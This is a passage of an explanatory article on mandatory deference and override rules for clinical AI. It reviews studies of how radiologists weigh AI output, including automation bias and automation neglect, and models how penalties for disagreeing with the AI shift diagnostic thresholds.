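# Mandatory deference and override rules for clinical AI: effects on physician autonomy in diagnosis

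## What override rules are and what autonomy in diagnosis means

Override rules for clinical AI govern what a clinician must do when an AI system's output differs from the clinician's own reading of a scan, a test or a patient's record. An override is a decision to act against the output. Hospitals, screening programmes, legislatures and courts set these rules. Some only require the clinician to look at the output, while others require a written reason for disagreeing or a colleague's approval. A deference rule goes further and makes the AI's output the default action, with few or no exceptions. Under voluntary use, no such rule applies, and the clinician may consult the system or set it aside without having to explain or face a penalty.

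Suppose a man comes to an emergency department after a fall. The radiologist reads his head CT scan, sees no bleeding and is ready to report it as normal. But an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding has marked a small bright area near the skull.

The mark is sometimes right. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes a head CT that the final report wrongly called normal, although the tool had correctly flagged a bleed. The same tool also flagged 46 scans that had no bleed, 16 of them because of calcium deposits and seven because of tumours. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency head scans, 176 of which had a bleed. Together, the three tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, eight of which a second radiologist also missed. The tools also raised false alarms, many of which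 a human reader could easily dismiss. The radiologist reading the fallen man's scan does not know for certain whether the mark shows a real bleed or is a false alarm.

### The scale of rules

Under voluntary use the radiologist may glance at the mark or never open it, and signs the normal report either way. Here is the same scan under each kind of rule, from the mildest to the strictest:

1. Compulsory viewing: the radiologist must open the AI's output before signing, and can then report the scan as normal without a word about the mark.
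2. Compulsory acknowledgement: the radiologist must answer the mark, for instance by labelling it a false alarm. No explanation is necessary.
3. A recorded reason, or justification requirement: the normal report goes out once the radiologist has written down why the mark is wrong ("old calcification", say). An alert that a clinician can pass by responding to it is a soft stop.
4. Another person's approval: the normal report waits until a second doctor agrees with it. This is a hard stop, which blocks the action unless someone else intervenes.
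5. Default action with narrow exceptions: the man is treated as a patient with a bleed, perhaps with admission and a repeat scan, unless his case fits one of a few listed exceptions.
6. Action with no clinician reading: the software's output alone sends him down that path. No radiologist reads the scan first, so there is no normal reading to set against the mark.

Germany's *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024), a federal ordinance in force since 1 July 2024, permits CT screening of heavy smokers for lung cancer and requires a radiologist to read each scan first without detection software and then with it. The ordinance does not use the term AI, but defines the software as a program that supports a doctor's reading by analysing the image data. An article from the Landesärztekammer Hessen, the medical chamber of the state of Hesse, also describes the software as compulsory.

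The environment ministry's *Bekanntmachung der Begründung zur Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024) explains that the radiologist first reads the scan without the software's influence, then looks again at the areas the software marks as suspicious. If the radiologist still considers the scan normal, no second doctor has to see it, so a mark can alter the report only by changing the radiologist's mind.

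HANSE, a lung screening trial in northern Germany, provides an example of acknowledgement. *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization* describes how a radiologist read the scan, the software proposed nodules, and the radiologist then labelled each one as correct or as a false positive. The radiologist's label was final, and false positives were removed from the report.

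*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study of head CT at several centres, proposes a rule close to the approval rule: a specialist must verify each positive result from the AI, though possibly after a delay. The proposal rests on the finding that the AI and the radiologists missed different bleeds. The radiologists missed 12, all of which the AI caught, and they caught all 45 that the AI missed. But the AI flagged 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, against 0.17% for the radiologists, so specialists would have to check about one bleed-free scan in eight. A second doctor doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In the comparison of three tools, both radiologists missed the same eight bleeds, though an approver who sees the AI's mark at least knows where to look.

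Between approval and default action the burden of acting changes sides. Up to that point nothing happens to the patient on the AI's word until a clinician decides that it should. Beyond it, something happens unless a clinician stops it. The American Medical Association (AMA) draws a similar line in *CPT Appendix S*, its guide to describing AI services in the codes that American physicians use to report their work for payment. The appendix sorts software into three categories:

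- Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data for a physician to interpret.
- Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, without drawing a conclusion from it.
- Autonomous software generates the interpretation itself.

The autonomous category has three levels. At level I, a physician must decide whether to implement or reject the recommendation. At level II, the physician has a reasonable opportunity to block an action before it takes effect. At level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes. The AMA revised this text in May 2026. The earlier version, the *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, was blunter about level III, where the physician needed the "initiative to contest".

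These categories describe software and override rules describe duties, so a tool's category doesn't determine which rule applies to it. A hospital could build an approval rule around a tool that only marks bright spots. At the far end of the scale, though, category and duty mostly coincide. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists an American billing code, 92229, for retinal imaging with automated analysis and a diagnostic report at the point of care. In *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the AMA counts 43 codes classified under the taxonomy, up from one in 2021, but these span all three categories.

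### How often a flag is right

Whether these rules help patients depends partly on how often the AI's flags are correct, which a few standard measures describe. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* gives counts for 495 head scans of patients who had been treated for stroke through a catheter. The researchers compared the AI's output with a reference standard, meaning the best available judgement of whether each scan showed a bleed.

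| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags a bleed | 189 (true positives) | 46 (false positives) | 235 |
| AI flags nothing | 8 (false negatives) | 252 (true negatives) | 260 |
| Total | 197 | 298 | 495 |

A false positive is a flag on a scan with no bleed, and a false negative is a bleed that the AI does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the AI flags, here 189 of 197, or 95.9%. Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it does not flag, here 252 of 298, or 84.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that have a bleed, here 189 of 235, or 80.4%.

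That last figure is the wrong one for judging an override rule, because most flags are on scans where the radiologist has also seen the bleed and no rule is needed. The routine radiology reports on the same 495 scans missed 16 bleeds and wrongly reported 11. So among the AI's flags on scans whose reports mentioned no bleeding, at most 16 were right and at least 35 (46 minus 11) were wrong. The positive predictive value of a flag that contradicted the radiologist was therefore at most 31%.

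Bleeding was also unusually common in this group, at 40% of scans, compared with 4.5% in the comparison of three tools. In that comparison, a tool with the sensitivity and specificity in the table would flag about 169 of the 176 bleeds and about 575 scans without one. Its positive predictive value across all flags, disputed or not, would drop to about 23%. This estimate is rough because many of the false alarms after stroke treatment occurred beside stroke-damaged tissue, which is less common in ordinary emergency scans. Still, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* also reports many false alarms. The AI flagged six of the 12 bleeds that the residents (doctors in specialist training) had missed, but it also flagged 101 scans with no bleed.

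A flag that is wrong two times in three may well deserve another look, since looking again takes little time and a missed bleed can be fatal. It is a much weaker reason to treat the patient over the radiologist's objection. Rules higher on the scale therefore need more evidence.

The measures above describe the AI alone. The patient's diagnosis also depends on what the clinician does with the output. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. A radiologist who changes "normal" to "bleed" without looking at the scan again shows automation bias even if the AI was right, and so does one who drops a well-founded suspicion because the AI flagged nothing. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven qualitative studies and found this concern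 in six, one of which tied it particularly to mandated use. These findings reflect doctors' expectations rather than measurements of their behavior.

### Autonomy in diagnosis

Researchers have no agreed definition of physician autonomy, as Grosser and colleagues point out. One model that they keep returning to dates from 1986, when Schulz and Harrison compared physicians in West Germany, Britain and the United States and divided autonomy into seven components. Grosser (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, applied all seven to medical AI. Four are clinical:

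- acceptance of patients, which a health system limits when it compels doctors to take or refuse certain people;
- control over diagnosis and treatment, which clinical protocols and caps on test costs limit;
- control over the evaluation of care, which peer review and audits limit;
- control over other professionals, which shrinks when doctors cannot manage other staff directly or give precise instructions in a referral.

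The other three are choice of specialty and practice location, control over earnings, and control over the nature and volume of medical tasks.

An override rule most directly affects control over diagnosis and treatment, but the model helps identify its other effects. If physicians must give written reasons for overrides, auditors can count them, which affects the evaluation of care. A compulsory second look takes time, which affects the volume of tasks. A rule requiring a colleague's approval gives that colleague a veto over the diagnosis. A hospital could truthfully tell its radiologists that they remain free to diagnose as they see fit while increasing its control over the other areas of their work.

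Grosser notes that the model may not match what doctors mean by autonomy. In a pretest with seven German hospital physicians, three of the components produced no relevant themes, though unclear interview questions were probably part of the reason. The model also lists the components of autonomy without explaining why doctors should have it.

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) uses a narrower definition that suits diagnosis better. Autonomy here is the physician's freedom to judge what is medically indicated in the given situation and to propose it to the patient. The definition leaves out the profession's right to regulate itself and a doctor's right to refuse a procedure, such as an abortion, on grounds of conscience.

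The argument for physician autonomy starts from the aim of medicine, which is to promote the patient's health and well-being while respecting the patient's wishes. General rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances, so someone must have the discretion to depart from them, and the physician has the knowledge to do so. The physician's autonomy is therefore a means of serving the patient. It differs in kind from the autonomy of patients, who may refuse a sensible treatment for a bad reason or for none. Physicians have no right to be arbitrary, and their discretion may justifiably be reduced if something else serves the patient better.

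This cuts both ways for override rules. If doctors demonstrably make better decisions for their patients with an AI system than without it, then on this account a physician has no right to ignore the system. That comes close to an endorsement of compulsory viewing for tools with proven benefit. But the physician keeps the right, and sometimes has the duty, to reject a recommendation when there are arguments that it is not the best for this particular patient. Funer and Wiesing set three conditions for exercising that right:

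- enough information about the system and its output to assess a recommendation;
- the competence to combine the output with other evidence and with the patient's preferences;
- voluntariness, meaning a setting in which the physician can depart from the output when the case justifies it.

In 2024 they knew of nobody calling for a duty to follow AI recommendations. But their premises could support such a duty if a system ever served individual patients better than a doctor's judgement did. Philosophers and lawyers now dispute whether that would be enough to justify one.

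### Who signs, and what disagreement costs

The voluntariness condition depends on more than a rule's wording. Formal authority is the power to sign the report, so that the law or the hospital treats the diagnosis as the radiologist's own. Practical freedom is how freely the radiologist can use that power, given the time, paperwork, scrutiny, discipline or legal risk that disagreement brings. Two hospitals can give their radiologists identical authority over the fallen man's scan, but if one reviews every override at a monthly meeting and the other reviews none, the radiologist at the first is less free to write "normal".

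Funer and Wiesing warn that without solid legal safeguards, AI recommendations could become "quasi-commands", because doctors would fear the legal consequences of departing from them. They add that doctors in short-staffed departments may not have time to review the output properly, and that financial incentives may make the extra review harder. They also say that, outside medicine, people who dispute an algorithm's output often need more and better evidence than was used to produce it. Doctors in the studies that Grosser and colleagues reviewed also feared being held liable for disagreeing with AI and having AI systems audit their past decisions.

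Rules can make agreeing with the AI take longer than overriding it. Under the German screening ordinance, a radiologist who dismisses the software's mark and reports a normal scan has no more to do. If the radiologist accepts the mark and reports a finding that needs follow-up, another radiologist must read the scan, and then the two assess it together. The ministry estimated that the first reading, with and without the software, takes about five minutes in total, and that the additional work takes 15 minutes of doctors' time.

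## How a penalty for disagreeing changes a diagnosis

A penalty for overriding the AI can change a diagnosis even when the clinician's opinion of the scan stays the same, because it changes how small the risk of disease has to be before she will let the patient go home. A short calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the size of this change. It starts from the textbook rule for choosing between two possible errors, which *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) also uses to describe how radiologists decide.

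### The risk at which a clinician dismisses a case

After reading a scan and seeing the AI's output, a clinician at a screening clinic either dismisses the case or recalls the person for further tests. Let M be the loss she assigns to a miss (dismissing someone who has the disease) and F the loss she assigns to a false alarm (recalling someone who doesn't). Both include harm to the patient to the extent that she cares about it. Correct decisions have zero loss.

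If she puts the probability of disease at p, dismissing has an expected cost of pM and recall has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. With no rule in force she dismisses when pM is the smaller of the two, which works out as:

p < F / (F + M)

Now suppose the AI flags the case and a rule makes dismissal cost her an extra k, whether or not she turns out to be right. This k is the override cost. It might be the minutes that a written reason takes, or the fear of a lawsuit. Dismissing now costs pM + k, so she dismisses only when:

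p < (F − k) / (F + M)

The rule can also bite in the other direction. If the AI clears the case and recalling the patient costs k, she recalls only when:

p > (F + k) / (F + M)

Say that a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, so M = 50 and F = 1.

| Override cost | AI flags the case: she dismisses below | AI clears the case: she recalls above |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (no rule) | 1.96% | 1.96% |
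| k = 0.5 | 0.98% | 2.94% |
| k = 1 | never dismisses | 3.92% |

A k of 0.5 is easy to reach. If a clinician would give up twenty minutes of her own time to spare one patient a needless recall, a ten-minute form has a k of 0.5. The form halves the highest risk at which she will dismiss a flag, but it affects only close calls. She still recalls the patient if she puts the risk at 5%, and she still fills in the form and dismisses the flag if she puts it at 0.5%.

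When k = 1, the form required to dismiss a flag is as much of a burden to the physician as a false alarm. Dismissing a flag therefore leaves her worse off unless she is certain that the patient is healthy, which she never is. In practice she is working under a deference rule, even if the hospital's policy says she is free to disagree.

The penalty k would have to reach 50, the full weight given to a miss, to stop her recalling patients whom the AI has cleared. A much smaller penalty is enough to make her recall every patient the AI flags, because a needless recall is given little weight.

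The penalty for overriding the software, k, can also be negative, as under the German lung screening ordinance, where accepting the software's mark creates more work than dismissing it. A busy radiologist is then willing to dismiss marks with a higher risk of cancer than if k were zero.

These results depend on the ratio of M to F. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ratio for chest X-rays from radiologists' own recommendations. In their median estimate, a false alarm was half as bad as a miss. With M = 2 and F = 1, the threshold without a rule is 33%. A penalty of k = 0.5, half the size of F, lowers the threshold to 17% for flagged cases and raises it to 50% for cleared ones. It would therefore change the decision for every flagged patient whose risk the radiologist puts between 17% and 33%.

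### Two clinicians who both believe 1.5%

Whether the lower threshold is good for patients depends on how the clinician arrived at p. In the earlier example with M = 50, if k is 0.5 and the clinician puts the risk on an AI-flagged scan at 1.5%, the rule makes her recall a patient she would otherwise have dismissed, because it lowers her threshold from 1.96% to 0.98%.

In one version of this case, the true risk is 3%, and she estimated 1.5% because she gave the AI's flag too little weight. Dismissing the patient has an expected loss of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, while recall has an expected loss of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. By leading her to recall the patient, the rule reduces the expected loss by 0.53.

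Now suppose the clinician is right to dismiss the suspicious spot. She has last year's scan, which the AI never saw, and the spot hasn't changed. The true risk is 1.5%, so the expected harm is 0.75 if she dismisses it and 0.985 if she recalls the patient. By making her recall the patient, the rule adds about 0.24 in expected harm and overrides the kind of knowledge the clinic employs her for.

The hospital can't distinguish these two clinicians by their decisions alone, since both hold the same belief and respond to the penalty in the same way. It can only estimate how common each type is. On these numbers, the rule does more good than harm if more than about 31% of such disagreements come from clinicians who give the AI too little weight. Requiring clinicians to write down a reason might help to separate the two types, but only if somebody reads the reasons. For example, "unchanged since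 last year" is a good reason and "looks fine to me" is a poor one.

A penalty for disagreeing with the AI can also do more harm in cleared cases than in flagged ones. If it makes a clinician recall a flagged patient they would have dismissed, the worst result is one false alarm, with a harm of 1, whereas if it stops a clinician from recalling a patient the AI cleared, the worst result is a missed disease, with a harm of 50. This is a reason to limit any penalty to dismissed flags and leave clinicians free to recall any patient. But the harm from false alarms still adds up when a tool raises as many as head CT tools do.

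### How radiologists combine their own reading with the AI's

The case for a penalty therefore depends on the claim that clinicians give AI output too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues tested this claim with 227 radiologists and 324 past chest X-ray cases from Stanford's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and a smaller group worked at VinMec, a hospital network in Vietnam.

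In the experiment's four conditions, radiologists read each X-ray with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding. It was not given the clinical history, so the history represents the knowledge that a clinician has and an AI lacks.

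The researchers used three designs, because a radiologist who sees the same case twice may remember it:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition, and never saw a case twice.
- 33 read 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case.
- 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present, then recommended whether to follow up. Radiologists did not have to follow the AI and faced no penalty for ignoring it. The experiment therefore measures how they form p when using the AI is voluntary, but provides no data on k.

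Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read every case. "Accuracy" here means agreement with their average assessment. The main results concern two broad findings: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. When the radiologists could see the predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they took about 4% longer over each case. The clinical history did help modestly, reducing the average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%.

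The 78% figure depends on using the Mount Sinai panel as the standard. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average reading of the other participants who had the clinical history, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists. AI assistance still didn't help under this alternative standard, and radiologists did slightly worse with the AI than without it.

The average of roughly zero conceals gains and losses that cancel out. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when the AI was itself unsure. They helped radiologists who had been uncertain, and harmed those who had already been confident, on their own reading, that nothing was there. A reader who used all the information correctly would never do worse, on average, for having more of it. So the radiologists were making mistakes in how they combined the AI's evidence with their own, and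 the researchers fitted a model to find out which:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. For a reader who combines the evidence correctly, b and d both equal 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

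An error of that size is enough to produce the first clinician in the example above. Suppose her own reading puts the risk at 1.2%, and the AI's flag, correctly understood, multiplies the odds by 2.6. The right answer is then about 3%. If she trusts her own reading fully and gives the flag a weight of 0.26, she multiplies the odds by only 1.28 and ends up at about 1.5%. (This only shows that the error is big enough. The researchers treated every probability below 5% as 5% when they fitted the model, so they did not measure how radiologists handle risks this small.)

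The other mistake, according to the best-fitting model, is that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as if it were independent evidence. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account much of what the AI reports and ends up counting it twice. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect.

Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and thinks disease is fairly likely. The AI puts the probability at 40%, which seems to confirm her view because it is well above the share of patients who have the disease. But the AI's prediction is based on the same patch she has already seen, so a figure of only 40% should, if anything, make her less sure. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while correct updating would have lowered them. In 22.5% of all readings, the AI's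 prediction supported a change in one direction when considered alone, but in the opposite direction once the radiologist's own reading was taken into account. In those cases, the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate.

A penalty for dismissing the AI's flags might reduce one of these errors but could worsen the other. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if radiologists' only error were underweighting the AI, showing them its predictions could never make their decisions worse. A modest penalty might then recover some of the benefit they lose by underweighting it. But a radiologist who counts the same evidence twice may already have shifted her assessment too far towards the AI's, or changed it when she should have kept it. In that case, the penalty pushes her further in the wrong direction.

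The estimates themselves are also somewhat uncertain. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) first circulated the experiment as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, without peer review, and the August 2026 version uses a different statistical method to estimate what a correct reader would have concluded. In an alternative model that allows for the overlap between the two readings, b rises to 0.53. That model fits the data much worse, but it still implies that radiologists give the AI too little weight.

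### Who gains from the AI

A hospital has little basis in the data for targeting a penalty at the radiologists who need it. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of the radiologists in their study did better on average with the AI's predictions, and the rest did no better or did worse.

A secondary analysis of 140 of these radiologists tested, across 15 findings, whether it was possible to predict who would benefit from the AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, each radiologist's average error without the AI was between about 6 and 14 points. With the AI, the change ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who improved.

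Skill did not predict how much a radiologist benefited from AI either, which is more surprising, since weaker readers would seem to have more to gain. They do appear to gain more in the data, but only as an artefact of how skill and benefit were measured. A radiologist who has bad luck with a set of cases will probably do better on the same cases next time, with or without AI, and that improvement looks like a benefit of AI. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once skill was measured on one set of cases and benefit on another.

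The size of the AI's error mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the right answer, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When the prediction was more than 80 points out, their error rose by almost 17 points, though this happened in only a few hundred readings. The radiologists could not reliably tell bad predictions from good ones, which undermines the assumption that clinicians who use the tool voluntarily will notice when to set it aside. This is equally a problem for a penalty, which discourages clinicians from rejecting bad predictions as well as good ones.

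These data do not support a rule that exempts senior radiologists or binds only the weaker ones. Realistic self-assessment looks more promising as a criterion. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI.

### Giving each case to the radiologist or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude instead from the same results that if radiologists combine the two sources badly, it may be better not to ask them to do so. They propose sorting cases by the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, it decides alone, because even where seeing its predictions made radiologists more accurate, they were still less accurate than the AI by itself. When the AI is unsure, a radiologist decides, usually without seeing the prediction.

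In the calculation for airspace opacity, which prices each radiologist reading at $10, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, more cases go to radiologists, up to 51% of the total, and they read most of these without the AI. At its most accurate, this arrangement would produce fewer and less costly errors than radiologists reading everything alone, and would save $4.90 a case in their time. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

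No clinic has tried this; it is a calculation from the experimental data. The calculation treats each finding separately, whereas a real X-ray may show several. It also counts one miss as two false alarms, which is the radiologists' own ratio. A screening programme that counts a miss as fifty false alarms would need to redo the calculation, and would presumably let the AI clear fewer people by itself.

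The split would also eliminate most overrides, since a radiologist would seldom see the AI's prediction for a case she was deciding. She would diagnose most of the cases she receives as freely as a radiologist in a hospital without AI, but she would have no control over the cases the AI decides, because she would never see them.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of arrangement directly, although not in medicine. They asked members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and got 73.5% right, compared with the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI every time.

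As in radiology, the near-tie hid large differences, which depended on how certain the AI was. When the AI was close to certain, people did worse than if they had simply followed it. When it gave even odds, they got 62% right, compared with an expected 50% for the AI alone. The best design let the AI decide when its probability of "true" was below 33% or above 69%, and left the other cases to people. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1% if those people could see the AI's probability and 74.8% if they couldn't. A second experiment with new participants found no reliable difference between the two.

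When the AI was not allowed to decide anything alone, however, showing people its probability raised predicted accuracy from 67.3% to 73.5%. Most of medicine does not yet let AI decide alone. But the radiologists, who are the closer comparison, gained nothing on average from looking at the AI's output, so this result is weaker support for making clinicians look at it than it might seem.

The fact-checkers also underweighted the AI, and the researchers could separate two possible causes, distrust of the AI and overconfidence. The fact-checkers gave the AI's probability about the right weight in itself but trusted their own information too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The radiology experiment had seemed to point to distrust of the AI, and nobody has settled which cause applies to clinicians.

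The cause matters for an override rule because a penalty has little effect on people who are very sure of themselves. For the patient whose true risk is 3%, a clinician who puts the risk at 1.5% changes her decision when k is 0.5. An overconfident colleague who puts it at 0.1% accepts the penalty and dismisses the flag anyway. The hospital would have to raise k to about 0.95 to change his decision, and at that level hardly any clinician would dismiss a flag, including the one who has last year's scan.

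## Rules that require doctors to look at the AI's reading

A doctor can comply with a compulsory viewing rule in seconds by opening the AI's output. She can then write whatever report she thinks is right, so the override cost k is close to zero. But the rule affects p, her estimate of the risk, because she can't form it as if she had never seen the AI's answer.

Doctors would look at some of the AI's readings without a rule. The rule adds only the cases in which they would have skipped the AI because they were in a hurry, distrusted it or already felt sure. Policies differ on whether to require those extra looks. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026), calls AI a "non-obligatory aid" for radiologists. The German lung screening ordinance makes detection software obligatory, but only after the radiologist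 has read the scan alone.

### What a wrong suggestion does to the reader

Several experiments have measured the harm by giving readers wrong suggestions and counting how many follow them. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one from 2023. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

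The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience for readers who had not been told to follow the AI. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A study from July 2026 adds a comparison with unaided reading. Its test set of 60 mammograms included 14 with a false negative from the AI and 14 with a false positive, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity on the false negatives was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also fixed their eyes on these cases less, and for shorter periods. So the AI's answer seems to have changed how the readers searched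 the image, as well as how they weighed what they found. A radiologist who searches less thoroughly has less evidence of her own for disagreeing with the AI.

False alarms can sway readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI marks and once without. Where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. This is some evidence that experience protects against false alarms, but the groups were small, and experience protected readers much less in the Cologne experiment.

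The planted errors in these mammography experiments were far more common than errors would be in a useful product. The results therefore show roughly how much damage a wrong answer does once a reader has seen it, but not whether requiring readers to look at the AI's answer does more harm than good overall. That also depends on how often the AI is right and the reader would have been wrong.

### AI first, AI second and AI on request

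A hospital that wants its radiologists to see the AI's answer also has to decide when they see it. There are three common arrangements:

- AI-first reading: the AI's answer is already on the screen when the radiologist opens the scan. She searches the image with the answer in view and records one diagnosis. Nobody can tell afterwards what she would have written alone.
- AI-second reading: the radiologist reads the scan and records her own answer. The AI's answer then appears, and she keeps or changes hers. The hospital has both versions on file.
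- AI on request: the answer stays hidden until the radiologist asks for it, which makes this voluntary use.

AI-second reading, in which radiologists commit to their own reading before seeing the AI's, seems the safer way to require them to look at it, because the AI can't influence their initial judgment. Filippo Pesapane and his team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested this in 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart: first alone, then with the AI's suggested grades, and finally with those grades plus heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The researchers moved 30% of the suggested grades up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

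Six people each read 200 mammograms, 30 per cent of which had an altered grade. This gave 360 readings with an altered grade, split equally between AI-first and AI-second. In the session without heatmaps, the readers' errors followed the AI in 65 of the 180 AI-first readings (36.1%) and 61 of the 180 AI-second readings (33.9%).

The two figures count slightly different errors. The AI-first figure counts readings in which the radiologist went along with the altered grade. The AI-second figure counts only those in which the radiologist first gave the correct answer and then changed it to the altered grade, which happened in about a third of AI-second readings. The AI-first figure probably includes some radiologists who would have chosen the wrong grade even without the AI, and the AI-second figure excludes them. If so, reading alone first protected radiologists even less than the 2.2-point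 difference suggests.

That difference is also very uncertain. Even if all the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 points in favour of AI-first reading to about 12 points in favour of AI-second reading. The real interval is presumably wider, because the readings came from only six people. The study can't show that order makes no difference, but it does count against any rule that relies on order alone. On these figures, a hospital that did nothing except make its radiologists read first would still let through about a third of errors of this kind.

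Half of the mammograms showed cancer and all the readers worked at one centre, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary screening. On the mammograms with unaltered grades, accuracy rose from 86.2% without the AI to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. The researchers still suggest that radiologists first read each mammogram unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI's reading. Their data give little reason to expect this to prevent errors directly, but it would let a hospital find out which diagnoses the AI changed and whether it improved them. AI-first reading leaves no record of the radiologist's unaided impression to compare.

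In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a large language model. The researchers used the drafts to compare plans with and without AI for the same patient. On-site physicians judged the plans without knowing which was which.

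Radiologists can also rely on an AI too little. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eight radiologists prostate MRI scans from patients with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. In the first round, the radiologists diagnosed each of 75 cases alone, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. At least 30 days later, they read 100 cases, half of them repeats, with the AI's prediction shown from the start.

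The radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, mainly because they rejected too many of its correct predictions. They followed the AI more often when they saw its prediction first, though their accuracy did not improve significantly. The order may not explain this change, because before the second round each radiologist had studied a page of statistics comparing their own accuracy with the AI's, and that alone could have persuaded some of them to trust it more.

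The Milan and prostate results are compatible. Pesapane's team counted what happened when the AI was wrong, so following it could only look bad. Chen and colleagues counted all cases, and the AI they tested was more accurate than the readers, so agreeing with it more often could have been an improvement. A reading order that makes doctors agree with the AI more will save some patients and harm others, and the balance depends on whether the doctors or the AI are more accurate when they disagree.

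Time pressure probably matters too. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments, mostly with lay people, on when to show an AI's recommendation. People who have to give a provisional answer first can be less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In one experiment, people who saw a wrong prediction at the start moved away from it less when they had less time. In another, people who decided before seeing the AI's advice stuck more closely to their first answer when they were rushed. If hurried radiologists behave similarly, they will be more likely to miss the AI's mistakes if they see its reading first, and their own if they read the image first.

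When doctors see the AI's reading only on request, they choose the cases. This has an advantage, because the radiologists whom AI predictions helped in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were the uncertain ones, who are presumably more likely to ask. But a viewing rule is meant to reach doctors who are confidently wrong, and they will not ask.

### Showing the AI's reasons

A viewing rule could also require the doctor to look at an explanation, in the hope that she will notice when the AI is wrong. This seemed to work in Milan. When doctors saw heatmaps, they erred by following the AI in 32 of 180 AI-first readings (17.8%) and 31 of 180 AI-second readings (17.2%), about half the earlier rates.

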